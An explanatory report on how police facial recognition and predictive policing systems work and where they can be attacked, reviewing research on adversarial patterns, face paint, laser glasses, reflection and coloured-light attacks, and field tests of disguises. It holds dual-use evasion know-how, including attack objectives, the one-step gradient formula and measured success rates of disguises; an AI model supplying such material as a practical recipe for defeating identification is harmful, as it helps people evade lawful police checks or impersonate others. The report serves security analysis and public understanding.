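# Security vulnerabilities of facial recognition and predictive policing systems in use

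## How do face recognition and predictive policing work, and where are they open to attack?

Facial recognition software estimates how similar two faces are. Police use it to identify an unknown person or to find a wanted person in a crowd. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved, mostly from past police records. Either can give an officer a reason to focus on a particular person or street, so an error may lead to a needless stop, a wrongful arrest or a failure to spot a wanted person.

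A security vulnerability in these systems is a point where someone can cause a wrong answer on purpose. Many other wrong answers have innocent causes, such as a blurred picture or a crime that nobody reported. Vulnerabilities can be found by following the data from where it enters the system to the officer who acts on the result. Face recognition cameras record whatever strangers choose to show them, while predictive policing software uses records typed by police officers and call handlers, so the two technologies have different weak spots.

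### From a face to a name

A search begins with a probe image, the picture of the unknown person. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, describe the usual steps. A detector finds the face and puts a box around it. An alignment step then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, and shifts the face into a standard position. Alignment raised the accuracy of Google's FaceNet network from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing two thirds of the errors.

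Some systems then run a spoof check, also known as liveness detection, to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera. *Attacks Against Face Recognition Systems*, a review for the Alan Turing Institute (Maple, Epiphaniou and Leyva, 2023), describes checks that track facial movements such as blinking. Liveness detection suits a passport gate, where the traveller is present, but a detective cannot use it on a still from a shop's CCTV.

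Next, a neural network turns the face into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred). Training has adjusted the network so that images of one person give embedding lists that lie close together. The software then compares the probe's embedding with those in the reference database, the stored images of known people, and works out a similarity score for each. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

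s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a is the embedding of the probe and b is an embedding from the database; a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are their lengths. Two embeddings that point in the same direction score 1. Vendors rescale this number differently, so a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another.

The match threshold is the score above which the system reports a possible match. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) gives 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the setting in some police systems. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong matches but more missed ones. The system outputs an alert or a list of candidates, ranked by similarity, which a person then reviews. Before that review, the software has only compared lists of numbers, and an attacker needs only to push one score above the threshold to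 cause a false match or below it to avoid a correct one.

### One face against one, and one against many

One-to-one verification checks whether two images show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. One-to-many identification compares one image, called the probe, with everyone in a database. Most police use is one-to-many, and the British government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) divides it into three kinds.

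In retrospective facial recognition, police run a search after an event, using an image from a source such as CCTV, a video doorbell or social media. The main British database for this, the Police National Database, holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. A trained operator compares the candidate matches with the search image by eye and passes any confirmed match to an investigating officer, who has time to look for other evidence.

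Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing cameras in a public place with a watchlist. When it finds a match, a nearby officer decides within moments whether to stop the person. If there is no match, the system deletes the face data immediately. Police also destroy the watchlist after each operation, so a tampered watchlist would cause harm for one day, while a wrong entry in a permanent database can cause harm for years.

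Operator-initiated recognition falls between the two. An officer who has already stopped someone photographs them with a phone app to check who they are. South Wales and Gwent police use it, and POST reports a trial by the Metropolitan Police in London.

### How to count the errors

Two rates describe how well a one-to-many system performs at a given threshold:

True positive identification rate = searches that return the right person ÷ all searches for people who are in the database

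False positive identification rate = searches that return anyone above the threshold ÷ all searches for people who are not in the database

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the live algorithm that the South Wales and Metropolitan forces use. According to the factsheet, the algorithm had an 89% chance of identifying someone on the watchlist and, at worst, a 1 in 6,000 chance of a false alert with 10,000 images on the list. The laboratory also found that a search of the Police National Database returned the correct person 99% of the time if that person was in it.

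Every extra face in a database is another chance of a wrong match. If one comparison between two different people goes wrong with probability p, and the database holds N people, then a search for someone who is absent returns a false candidate with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

A false alert rate of one in 6,000 with 10,000 images implies a p of about 1 in 60 million. At the same p, about a quarter of searches for people who are not in a database of 16.5 million records would return at least one false match. This estimate is rough because the formula treats comparisons as independent, which they are not when people look alike, and because the national database uses a different algorithm. But it shows why a setting that works well for a watchlist can give investigators many false matches when they search a much larger database.

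Published error rates also depend on the denominator used. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 live alerts in London in 2024–25 were true, and gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%. That rate is the ten false alerts as a share of the roughly three million faces scanned. As a share of alerts, they are about 0.5%. Both rates are fair, but the share of alerts is more relevant to someone the police have just stopped.

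The true positive rate is much harder to measure on the street because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past the camera without setting off an alert. A person who successfully disguises their face therefore does not appear in these statistics.

### Forecasting places

Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crime will be recorded. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the law professor Andrew Ferguson said the idea of doing this by algorithm arose around 2009. One early tool borrowed from earthquake research. Certain property crimes tend to have "aftershocks", either because the same group returns or because the place stays vulnerable. Shootings can show a similar pattern. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe found that in the two weeks after a shooting in Philadelphia, another within 400 feet was 33% more likely than expected.

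Statisticians call the corresponding model self-exciting. A standard form of it is

λ(x, t) = μ(x) + Σ θ · ω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)) · k(x − xᵢ)

where the sum runs over every recorded crime i that happened before time t. The symbols are:

- λ(x, t): the forecast rate of crime at place x and time t
- μ(x): the background rate, the level usual for that place
- xᵢ and tᵢ: the place and time of recorded crime i
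- θ: the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off directly
- ω: the speed at which this effect fades
- k: a function that spreads the effect over the neighbourhood, strongest near the crime itself, and adds up to one over the whole map
- e: the constant 2.718…

If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary recorded today adds 0.02 expected crimes a day to the area around it. That addition falls to about 0.01 after a week and about 0.001 after a month. The software totals the forecast for each cell of a grid and marks the highest cells for patrol. PredPol, the best-known American product, drew 500-by-500-foot boxes separately for each shift and type of crime.

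The formula uses only recorded crimes, so an unreported burglary doesn't affect the forecast, while a false report counts as much as a true one. Where patrols produce new records, forecasts can also influence the data used for later forecasts.

Some other tools also use the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events. Risk terrain modelling identifies places where several physical risks overlap, such as petrol stations that stay open late. But police records are still the main input these tools share. *Stuck in a Pattern* (Robinson and Koepke, 2016), a survey for the American policy group Upturn, describes ten systems, all of which used past crime data. Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop about a Swedish comparison in which past crimes alone predicted nearly as well as a richer mix of data. If that holds generally, a buyer cannot avoid the effects of bad records by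 choosing a more sophisticated model.

The kind of record still affects the predictions. The earthquake-inspired tool used reported incidents and calls for service, but not arrests. That reduces the influence of officers' choices about whom to arrest, but gives more weight to people who call the police.

### Scoring people

Person-based prediction scores individuals by their estimated risk of committing or suffering crime. Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, the standard example, ranked between 400 and 1,400 people whom a program rated most likely to be involved in a shooting, as shooter or victim. According to Robinson and Koepke, the program used a person's own record and the offences, recorded gang affiliations and other criminal justice records of people arrested alongside them. One false entry could therefore raise the scores of several people, including some it did not mention.

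Beware, a commercial product, gave people and addresses a numerical threat score and a colour. It drew on social media and information bought from data brokers as well as police files. Robinson and Koepke could not find out from published sources what the score was meant to measure. A police force that doesn't know what a score measures can hardly tell whether someone has manipulated it.

### The points an attacker can reach

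Face recognition and crime forecasting share most of their entry points, though the same point can mean quite different things in each.

| Point of entry | Face recognition | Crime forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | A person alters their face, or holds up a photograph | Someone stages or falsely reports an incident |
| Camera feed | Other video replaces the camera's | A false reading comes from a sensor, such as a number-plate reader |
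| Model | Someone changes the network or its threshold | Someone changes the weights or the map settings |
| Training data | Corrupted face images teach the network a wrong lesson | Corrupted crime records do the same |
| Reference database | A face carries the wrong name, or is missing from the watchlist | A person's file is joined to someone else's record |
| Police records | A wrong custody record puts the wrong person on a watchlist | Invented, missing or misclassified crimes shift the forecast |
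| Operator | A reviewer accepts a wrong candidate or dismisses the right one | A supervisor overrides the forecast or trusts it blindly |

In a presentation attack, a person shows the camera something other than their own unaltered face, such as a mask. An injection attack replaces the camera's video before it reaches the software, so the attacker doesn't need a disguise. An adversarial example is an input altered by calculation to make a model get it wrong. Data poisoning corrupts the data that a model learns from or compares against. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in the model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

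Maple and colleagues reviewed 233 papers, selected from about 22,000 search results, and sorted attacks on face recognition into five groups by target: the input, the stored templates (embeddings), the model, the hardware that captures the image, and the transmission and storage of data. Attacks on the input and on the model were the most common, and some of the most severe threats did not require great technical skill. These counts reflect what researchers write about, which may be a poor guide to what criminals do. The review also mainly concerns digital identity systems, where attackers typically want to gain access, whereas someone avoiding a police camera usually wants to go unrecognised.

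### Who attacks, and what they need

Attacks differ first in the attacker's goal. Evasion means changing an input so that the system fails to recognise a person it should recognise (Kilany and Mahfouz call it obfuscation). Impersonation means changing it so that the system mistakes one person for another. Impersonating a particular person is usually harder than evasion, which succeeds with any wrong answer. Impersonating just anyone is easier when the database is large, because there are millions of faces to match. With forecasting software, the attacker may want to draw patrols to a street or away from it, or to put a rival's name on a list. An attacker may also want to cause so many false alerts that officers stop trusting the system.

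Attacks also depend on how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters and can calculate exactly which change to an image will alter the score. A black-box attacker lacks this information. Kilany and Mahfouz explain that such an attacker usually builds the altered image against a different model and hopes that it also fools the target, a property known as transferability. They add a middle case, in which the attacker needs full knowledge of a model to train an image generator but not to use it afterwards. Police suppliers seldom publish their models, so an outsider would mostly be limited to black-box attacks.

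An attacker's access often matters most. A passer-by can enter the scene a camera records, and any member of the public can phone in a false report. Reaching the camera feed requires a break-in or physical contact with the equipment, while a supplier has access to the model before any police force sees it. Maple and colleagues list insiders among seven types of threat actor, alongside cyber-criminals, terrorists and nation-states. Insiders deserve more emphasis than that in police systems, because they can interfere without any mathematics. An officer with the right password can remove a name from a watchlist, and one who writes crime reports can change a forecast without knowing that forecasting software exists.

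### What is in use at the end of 2026

Britain publishes more figures than most countries. POST reports that in 2024 police ran 252,798 retrospective searches and live systems in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites the police inspectorate's count of 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. The total is second-hand, but it fits the government's figure of roughly 25,000 searches a month on the national database.

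Thirteen of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition in March 2026, and others have started since. Cambridgeshire's force scanned 56,000 faces during its first operations, according to Elworthy's *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough* (2026). Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned a first deployment in Bath for 25 November, with equipment from South Wales. Essex Police, however, paused its live deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the data regulator's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (ICO, 2026).

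The government wants police to use facial recognition more. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, describes £11 million in funding to triple the number of live facial recognition vans, a new retrospective algorithm for forces to adopt from 2027, and plans for a specific law and a watchdog. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. An attacker has more time to study a fixed camera than one on a van.

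American use is harder to count because thousands of separate agencies buy and run their own systems. Many police departments search collections of mugshots, and border officers compare travellers with their passport and visa pictures. Immigration agents also carry Mobile Fortify, a phone app that scans faces on the street. The Department of Homeland Security told NPR that the app does not scrape social media or rely on publicly available data (*ICE has spun a massive surveillance web*, 2026).

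Forecasting software has fared worse over the past decade. Robinson and Koepke found in 2016 that at least 20 of the 50 largest American police forces had used it. Chicago retired its list in 2019. PredPol changed its name to Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023, and part of its business went to SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter. SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab, another early product, and renamed it ResourceRouter. Ferguson told the National Academies workshop that many of the first programmes had ended or changed their design, while predictive analytics had become a common part of everyday police systems. It is unclear how many forces still act on such forecasts, because a feature inside a larger software package is easier to overlook than a separate product.

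Some newer American tools belong to federal agencies. ELITE, which the data company Palantir built for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, helps agents find places where many people they might detain could be living. 404 Media reported in *ELITE: The Palantir App ICE Uses to Find Neighborhoods to Raid* that the tool takes in addresses from the federal health department and other sources. An out-of-date address in a health file could help send agents to the wrong street.

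In September 2026, Cox revealed in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* that Border Patrol has Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. He identified one in the Spokane sector on the Canadian border and one in the Laredo sector in Texas. The teams look at financial activity and other data and pass leads to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any particular crime. In May, a Montana officer pulled a man over on the interstate and told him it was for a partly obstructed number plate. A Border Patrol agent had in fact prompted the stop after seeing what he described as "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" (quoted in Techdirt).

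The existence of the teams seems well established, since the agent named his own unit in a government document. It is less clear how much of the selection, if any, a model did, because he describes a person reviewing databases. Techdirt is guessing when it describes bank records being fed in bulk into an algorithm. The agency has also not said how it obtained the data, a point that EPIC, a campaign group, presses in *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*. The driver, who had cannabis products in the car and now faces charges, learned of the team's part in the stop from a document that his side received in the pre-trial exchange of evidence. Someone whom police stopped on a faulty lead and then released would not have received such a document.

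## How can a changed appearance make a face matcher fail?

A face matcher compares embeddings, so a change in appearance affects the result only if it changes the embedding. A scarf does this crudely, by hiding part of the face. Someone who makes an adversarial example calculates which change will move the similarity score most, then applies it to an image file or a real face. The change may be too faint to notice, or it may be a bold pattern that would never make a human observer mistake one person for another.

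### How small changes add up

The simplest possible model multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and every weight is either +0.005 or −0.005. An attacker who knows the weights can darken each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brighten each pixel that has a negative one by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.00005, but all of them push in the same direction, so the total is

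10,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.5

Few people would notice a 1% change in brightness, but the resulting drop of 0.5 lowers a score from 0.8 to 0.3, far below a match threshold of 0.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their typical total is √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.005, a hundred times smaller. A network can therefore handle ordinary noise well and still fail when someone calculates the changes to lower the score. Training does little to prevent this, because photographs of real faces hardly ever contain 10,000 tiny changes that all shift the score in the same direction.

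Real networks are not weighted sums, but for small changes they behave roughly like one. The gradient takes the place of the weights: it gives, for every pixel, how quickly the output changes as that pixel changes. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, describe the standard one-step method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014:

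x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, ε the size of the change to each pixel, J a measure of the model's error and ∇ₓJ its gradient. The attacker brightens or darkens each pixel according to the sign of the gradient there. Later methods take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each. Attacks with stickers or glasses use the same calculation but make large changes to a few pixels instead of tiny changes to all of them.

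### Evasion and impersonation as equations

Both goals come down to choosing a pattern p that moves one similarity score:

Evasion: choose p to minimise s(f(xₚ), f(r)), until it falls below τ

Impersonation: choose p to maximise s(f(xₚ), f(y)), until it rises above τ

The network f turns an image into an embedding, and s is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. The image xₚ shows the attacker's face with the pattern on it, r is the attacker's own picture in the reference database, y is a picture of the target, and τ is the match threshold. If the database holds several pictures of the attacker, xₚ must score below τ against all of them to evade a match.

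An attacker can also try to evade recognition and impersonate someone else at the same time. In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026) combined a term that rewards similarity to the target with one that penalises similarity to the attacker until it falls below a set margin. They pasted the resulting patches into image files and tested them on FaceNet. Average similarity to the target rose from 18% to 48%, while similarity to the original person fell only from 75% to 69%. On average, the altered faces still resembled their owners more than their targets, and impersonation succeeded in 27% of cases.

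### From an image file to a real face

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 papers on attacks that change what the camera sees instead of editing the image it records. The attacker's pattern starts as a digital file, is made into a physical object, and becomes an image again when the camera records it. Both conversions lose information. Printers shift colours, skin bends, and the view changes with distance, angle and light. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) adds that the camera also alters the pattern through lens distortion, sensor noise, colour correction and video compression.

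The attacker can also change only part of the picture:

xₚ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

M is 1 where the pattern covers the face and 0 everywhere else. To make the pattern sturdy, designers test it on many simulated versions of the scene and minimise the average score:

minimise over p: average over t of s(f(t(xₚ)), f(r))

Each t is one simulated condition, such as a turned head, a dimmer light or a longer distance. This method is usually called expectation over transformation. Many designers add penalties for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which look odd, and for colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

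Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, measured how much it helps to optimise an attack over simulated conditions, though they tested this on a spoof check and not on a matcher. With one existing digital method, every image fooled the check, but only 3% of randomly turned, cropped or relit versions still worked. That method searches for images right at the model's decision boundary, so almost any change to them makes the attack fail. With the team's own method, the optimisation raised the share of versions that still worked from 53% to 87%, but it also raised the average number of attempts per image from 76 to 24,315. An attacker could not make that many attempts at a police camera, so they would have to do that work on another model first.

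### Why an attack on one model can work on another

Black-box attacks designed on a substitute network often work because networks that learn the same task from similar faces depend on similar features. Their gradients are therefore partly aligned, so a change that lowers one network's score tends to lower the other's. Vakhshiteh and colleagues note that attacks transfer more easily between networks of the same design than between networks of different designs. Attackers improve their chances by designing against several networks at once, so that the pattern doesn't depend on a quirk of one network. Some also restrict the pattern to face-like shapes.

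Claudel and colleagues report nearly perfect transfer in a related task, finding the same pedestrian in pictures from different cameras. They used mean average precision, which reaches 100% when all the correct pictures come first in the results. Their patch cut it from 90% to 0.4% on the network they had designed it for, and from 72% to 0.4% on a second network they had not used in designing it. But both networks were trained on the same images with the same objectives, an advantage that an outsider attacking a police supplier would not have. A more natural-looking patch left precision at 5% on the first network and 43% on the second, so it transferred much less well.

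In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed face-paint patterns on four face-recognition networks and tested each pattern on all four. The table shows accuracy after they overlaid their best chevron patterns on digital photographs. Without a pattern, every network scored at least 97%.

| Network used for the design | Accuracy of IResNet50 (synthetic training faces) | Accuracy of FaceNet | Accuracy of IResNet50 (real training faces) | Accuracy of TransFace |
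|---|---|---|---|---|
| IResNet50 (synthetic) | 50.7% | 9.0% | 82.8% | 85.3% |
| FaceNet | 55.5% | 0.6% | 57.9% | 36.4% |
| IResNet50 (real) | 68.3% | 15.2% | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| TransFace | 42.3% | 2.3% | 53.0% | 46.6% |

FaceNet failed against every pattern, whichever network the pattern was designed on, so the target's weakness mattered at least as much as the attacker's knowledge of the target. TransFace did worse against the pattern designed on FaceNet than against the one designed on TransFace itself, so the searches must have found good patterns rather than the best possible ones. An attacker evidently doesn't need access to the target network, but without it can't know beforehand whether a pattern will leave accuracy at 2% or at 85%.

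### Glasses, hats, masks and make-up

In the best-known early study, from 2016, Sharif and three colleagues put a calculated pattern on eyeglass frames. Frames cover little of the face, but they surround the eyes, which sit in much the same place in every aligned image. Claudel and colleagues cite success rates of up to 97% for evasion and 75% for impersonation against the networks of that time. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that the glasses do not work against more recent networks, and in their own comparison, Claudel and colleagues list a 9.1% success rate for impersonation with this method.

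A hat offers more room for a pattern, and size matters a great deal. *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of stickers in which covering 2.5% of the pixels instead of 0.5% raised the success rate from 10% to 90%. When Claudel and colleagues made their pedestrian patch three times smaller, precision recovered from 0.3% to 60%. An attacker will therefore struggle to make a pattern that is both strong and discreet.

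A face mask printed with a pattern also hides the nose and mouth, which helps with evasion but hinders impersonation because the attacker can no longer reshape those features. A spoof check may also detect that an item is flat. A 3D-printed surface worn on the face avoids the flatness. AT3D, a design method from Wei and colleagues, adjusts a small set of numbers that control the shape and texture of a model face, rather than every point on its surface. This makes the search faster and the attack more likely to work on other face matchers, and the printed results fooled some commercial products. The wearer needs a suitable printer and a close fit.

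Make-up is the least suspicious of these disguises if it looks like ordinary make-up. In one approach, researchers calculate which areas of a face most affect the match score, and a make-up artist applies ordinary cosmetics there. A person is less exact than a printer, though, and results vary from one application to the next. Impersonating someone with make-up may also require photographs of both people and a new design for each pair.

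### A test with painted faces

Borsukiewicz and colleagues, funded by the Luxembourg Army, wanted a pattern that would work on any face and that anyone could paint. They used only stripes and chevrons, which can be described with a few numbers for width, angle and colour. They then searched for numbers that would lower a network's similarity score for pictures of the same person, using 1,680 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public photo dataset.

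They then tested the patterns on ten networks. Seven were convolutional networks, which build up features from small neighbouring areas of an image, and three used transformers, a newer design that relates distant parts of the image to each other. In a second round of simulation, an image generator (GPT-5.2, through ChatGPT) painted the patterns onto 92 photographs of 32 people. The best pattern reduced the networks' average accuracy to 26%. A random pattern left it at 88%, as expected if random changes mostly cancel each other out.

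The third round used real paint on 20 volunteers of varied ethnic backgrounds. The team took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances, with volunteers unpainted, painted with a random pattern, and painted with each of two calculated patterns. People who normally wear glasses posed both with and without them. Each pattern took five to ten minutes to paint. The researchers set each network's threshold using that day's unpainted photographs, on which accuracy averaged 99.5%.

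Accuracy was 94.9% with the random pattern and 80.2% with the pattern that had cut it to 26% in simulation. With the second calculated pattern, which used a restricted range of colours, it was 82.8%. The 80.2% is an average, and accuracy varied widely between networks. Two versions of FaceNet fell to 49% and 55%, while all three transformers stayed above 90% and one small convolutional network, IResNet18, reached 97%. Glasses raised accuracy by about two percentage points on average.

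The gap between 26% and 80% may arise because the volunteers' pictures were all taken on one day, in good and steady light. Their similarity scores therefore started very high, and paint often did not lower them below the threshold. If paint takes 0.25 off the score, a pair that starts at 0.9 still matches at a threshold of 0.6, but a pair that starts at 0.8 does not. A dim CCTV still and a five-year-old custody photograph would start lower, so paint might work better against a police search than it did in this experiment. Several volunteers also found that their phones no longer recognised them, which the researchers put down to stricter thresholds.

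However, the test compared pairs of single pictures. A live camera records many frames of each passer-by, and one match is enough. The paint is also conspicuous. Borsukiewicz and colleagues say that covering the face would usually give simpler and stronger anonymity, and they present the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive.

### Light instead of objects

An attacker can use light to change how a face appears without fitting or printing anything, and can adjust it on the spot. Some researchers project a calculated pattern onto the face. Others change only the direction and strength of the lighting, which looks more natural. Cameras may register infrared light that people can't see, but many modern cameras have filters that block it. These countermeasures also become outdated. Wang and colleagues, who conducted the laser study, ran published pictures of an earlier pair of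 infrared glasses through two current face detectors, and both found the faces.

Researchers built a pair of glasses with a small infrared laser that shines into the camera. If the beam is too weak, the system recognises the wearer. If it is too strong, the system finds no face at all, and a gate may stay shut. Only a narrow range in between allows evasion, averaging 18 out of 190 power settings in trials with five wearers.

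Impersonation depended heavily on who the target was. Fifteen wearers tried to pass for each of five randomly chosen people at every setting. Nobody succeeded for two of the targets, and the success rate for the others stayed below 1%. The researchers explain that some pairs of faces are too far apart in the embedding space for a small disturbance to bridge the gap. When any identity in a database of 1,000 people would do, all 15 wearers matched at least one. The team reached success rates of around 80% within seconds by simulating the laser first and choosing wearers and settings that suited the target. This requires knowledge of the database and the network, and a camera 20 to 60 centimetres away, as at a passport gate but not on a police van.

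### The Ghost Attack

*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) revives a Victorian stage trick called Pepper's ghost. A sheet of glass stands at an angle between the camera and a face. The camera captures that face through the glass, along with the reflection of a second face shown on a tablet. The two images blend before they reach the lens, so the attacker needs no access to the software or knowledge of the network.

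The researchers used photographs of 100 people, with no live participants. They showed each photograph on a laptop, reflected another person's face over it, and filmed the result with a phone less than a metre away, varying the strength of the reflection. They ran 8,482 sampled frames through five open matchers, with thresholds set at two false match rates (the share of comparisons between different people that a matcher wrongly accepts).

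| Matcher | Matched the reflected person (5% false match rate) | Matched a third person (5%) | Matched the reflected person (1%) | Matched a third person (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 6.7% | 25.3% | 0.0% | 13.5% |
| VGG-Face | 6.1% | 20.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| buffalo_l | 9.3% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| AdaFace | 8.4% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| MagFace | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's headline success rate of 32.75% is ArcFace's total at the looser setting, and most of it is matches to someone who was in neither picture. At a 5% false match rate, one comparison in twenty between strangers succeeds without any attack. The tables give no rate of third-person matches for unaltered pictures, so it is hard to tell how many of these matches the reflection caused. The British live system described earlier makes roughly one false match in 60 million comparisons, which is about three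 million times stricter. The impersonation rates in the table are therefore weak evidence about attacks on police watchlists.

The attack looks stronger when counted by video. At the 1% setting, the number of videos with at least one accepted frame ranged from 2 to 81 out of 100, depending on the matcher. This would matter at an unattended door where the system checks repeatedly until it finds a match.

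The reflection was better at preventing a match with the first person than at producing a match with the second. At the 1% setting, the matchers recognised the person on the laptop in only 26% to 57% of frames. Without the reflection, three of them recognised the person in every picture, while VGG-Face missed about 4% and MagFace about 15%. The paper also reports an evasion rate of 35% to 45%, but it defines a successful evasion in more than one way, so the direct match rates are a better guide.

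Fitzsimmons and Czajka also report that three spoof checks passed 80% to 96% of the strongest attack frames. The same checks passed 90% to 95% of the photographs shown on a laptop with no reflection. A spoof check should reject a photograph on a screen, so these checks were failing even without the attack. Four detectors of morphs, which are digital blends of two faces, missed between 16% and 61% of the frames at a calibrated setting. The researchers expect the same results with living subjects, but this still needs testing because a real head has depth, moves, and reflects light differently from a screen.

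### Does an attack have to be inconspicuous?

Much of the research on adversarial examples focuses on changes that nobody can see. Cao and colleagues doubted that invisibility is what makes an attack dangerous, and built a cheap, obvious attack for comparison. Their method, AdvColor, shines coloured light on a printed photograph of the person the attacker wants to impersonate. The light defeats the spoof check, which should reject photographs, and the matcher then correctly recognises the person in the photograph.

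The team first compared AdvColor in simulation with four established digital attacks, using 200 images and allowing every method equally large changes. A basic version of AdvColor needed 34 attempts on average to fool the spoof check, while the best of the other attacks needed 189. The other attacks also tended to spoil the face, so at most 47% of their images passed the whole process of spoof check, quality check and matcher, compared with 72% for basic AdvColor and 94% for the full version. When the team lit real prints with a lamp, 96% passed the spoof check under the best conditions and 88% passed the whole process. In ordinary light, only 7% of the prints had passed the spoof check. The attack fooled two commercial spoof checks much less often, 10.6% and 3.2% of the time, although the team had not tuned the colours to either product.

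The researchers then recruited people in industry through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked which attacks worried them. They report 40 respondents, but their table of ages and jobs adds up to 50, and results such as 24% and 96% are possible with 50 people but not 40. Most respondents were engineers who develop or test algorithms. Of the respondents, 78% thought visible attacks were more harmful in practice than imperceptible ones, and 98% thought they were easier to carry out. Respondents cared most about whether attacks used cheap equipment and could be produced in quantity. Half said that customers had already reported such problems.

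The ranking of individual attacks deserves less trust than the general preference. AdvColor ranked highest for harmfulness and ease, but the researchers asking the questions had invented it, and they described each attack and its performance before asking for ratings. The respondents were also thinking of commercial products, many of which run without anyone watching. Police use varies. Officers stand near a live facial recognition van and would notice a face covered in chevrons, but a shop's CCTV may record the same face when no one is watching.

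## Do attacks on face recognition work outside the laboratory?

Some attacks work outside the laboratory, but success on photographs is a poor predictor of success in front of a working camera. Most of the experiments described so far used still pictures or people close to a lens. For *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) filmed disguised people walking through a building. They asked six product designers to imagine how someone could avoid recognition, rather than calculating a pattern mathematically.

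### Disguises from a design workshop

The designers came up with 120 ideas in two hours. The researchers mocked up 50 and tried them on themselves, and 19 fooled every combination of camera and software they used. All 19 hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose. Masks and false skin that left this area visible failed.

The team then made seven disguises for volunteers: three patterned snoods (thin fabric tubes pulled up over the face), dusty safety goggles, glasses that shine light at the camera, and two hats that shine light on the face. They put comfort before effectiveness. An early pair of ultraviolet glasses worked very well but needed wires and a bulky frame, so volunteers wore a less effective pair that used visible light.

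Fourteen white volunteers tried the disguises in three places. Two networks recognised every bare face at a mock access gate, where the camera pointed straight ahead. But one of them, VGG-Face, never exceeded 70% accuracy, even on bare faces, in a corridor with harsh spotlights or a hall with a camera near the ceiling. Poor light and a steep angle therefore hindered recognition even without a disguise. The team ran its larger test at the gate, where evading recognition was hardest.

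That test involved 39 people (22 white, 9 brown and 8 black, in the study's terms), each with one good photograph in the database. The researchers analysed 429 video clips with 54 combinations of open-source face detector, network and distance measure. The software sampled two frames a second and gave each clip the name it picked most often across those frames. In January 2024 the team ran the same clips through three newer networks. The table shows the share of people the best combination named correctly.

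| Worn | White, 2023 | White, 2024 | Brown, 2023 | Brown, 2024 | Black, 2023 | Black, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 89% | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 76% | 33% | 100% | 25% | 62% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 90% | 33% | 89% | 25% | 50% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 95% | 56% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Goggles | 40% | 68% | 44% | 89% | 43% | 38% |
| "Halo" hat, lit | 55% | 45% | 78% | 100% | 75% | 88% |

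These figures overstate how well the software would perform in practice, because they use the best combination for each disguise and a real operator has to choose one in advance. But the clips were the same in both years, so the improvement came from the software alone. The lined snood hid about four in five white wearers in 2023 but only one in four a few months later, and someone relying on it would have had no way of knowing that it had become less effective. One exception was the halo hat, which floods the face with white light. On white wearers, it worked slightly better against the newer networks than against the older ones.

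The researchers then added about 3,000 strangers to the database and used one fixed combination, built on a newer network called QMagFace. Accuracy barely fell for bare faces, but with goggles it fell from 50% to 24% for white participants, from 67% to 11% for brown participants and from 38% to 12% for black participants. Extra strangers reduce accuracy more when a disguise has already moved the embedding away from those of the person's other pictures. The Police National Database is thousands of times larger, but a police search returns a list of candidates, so the right person may appear further down.

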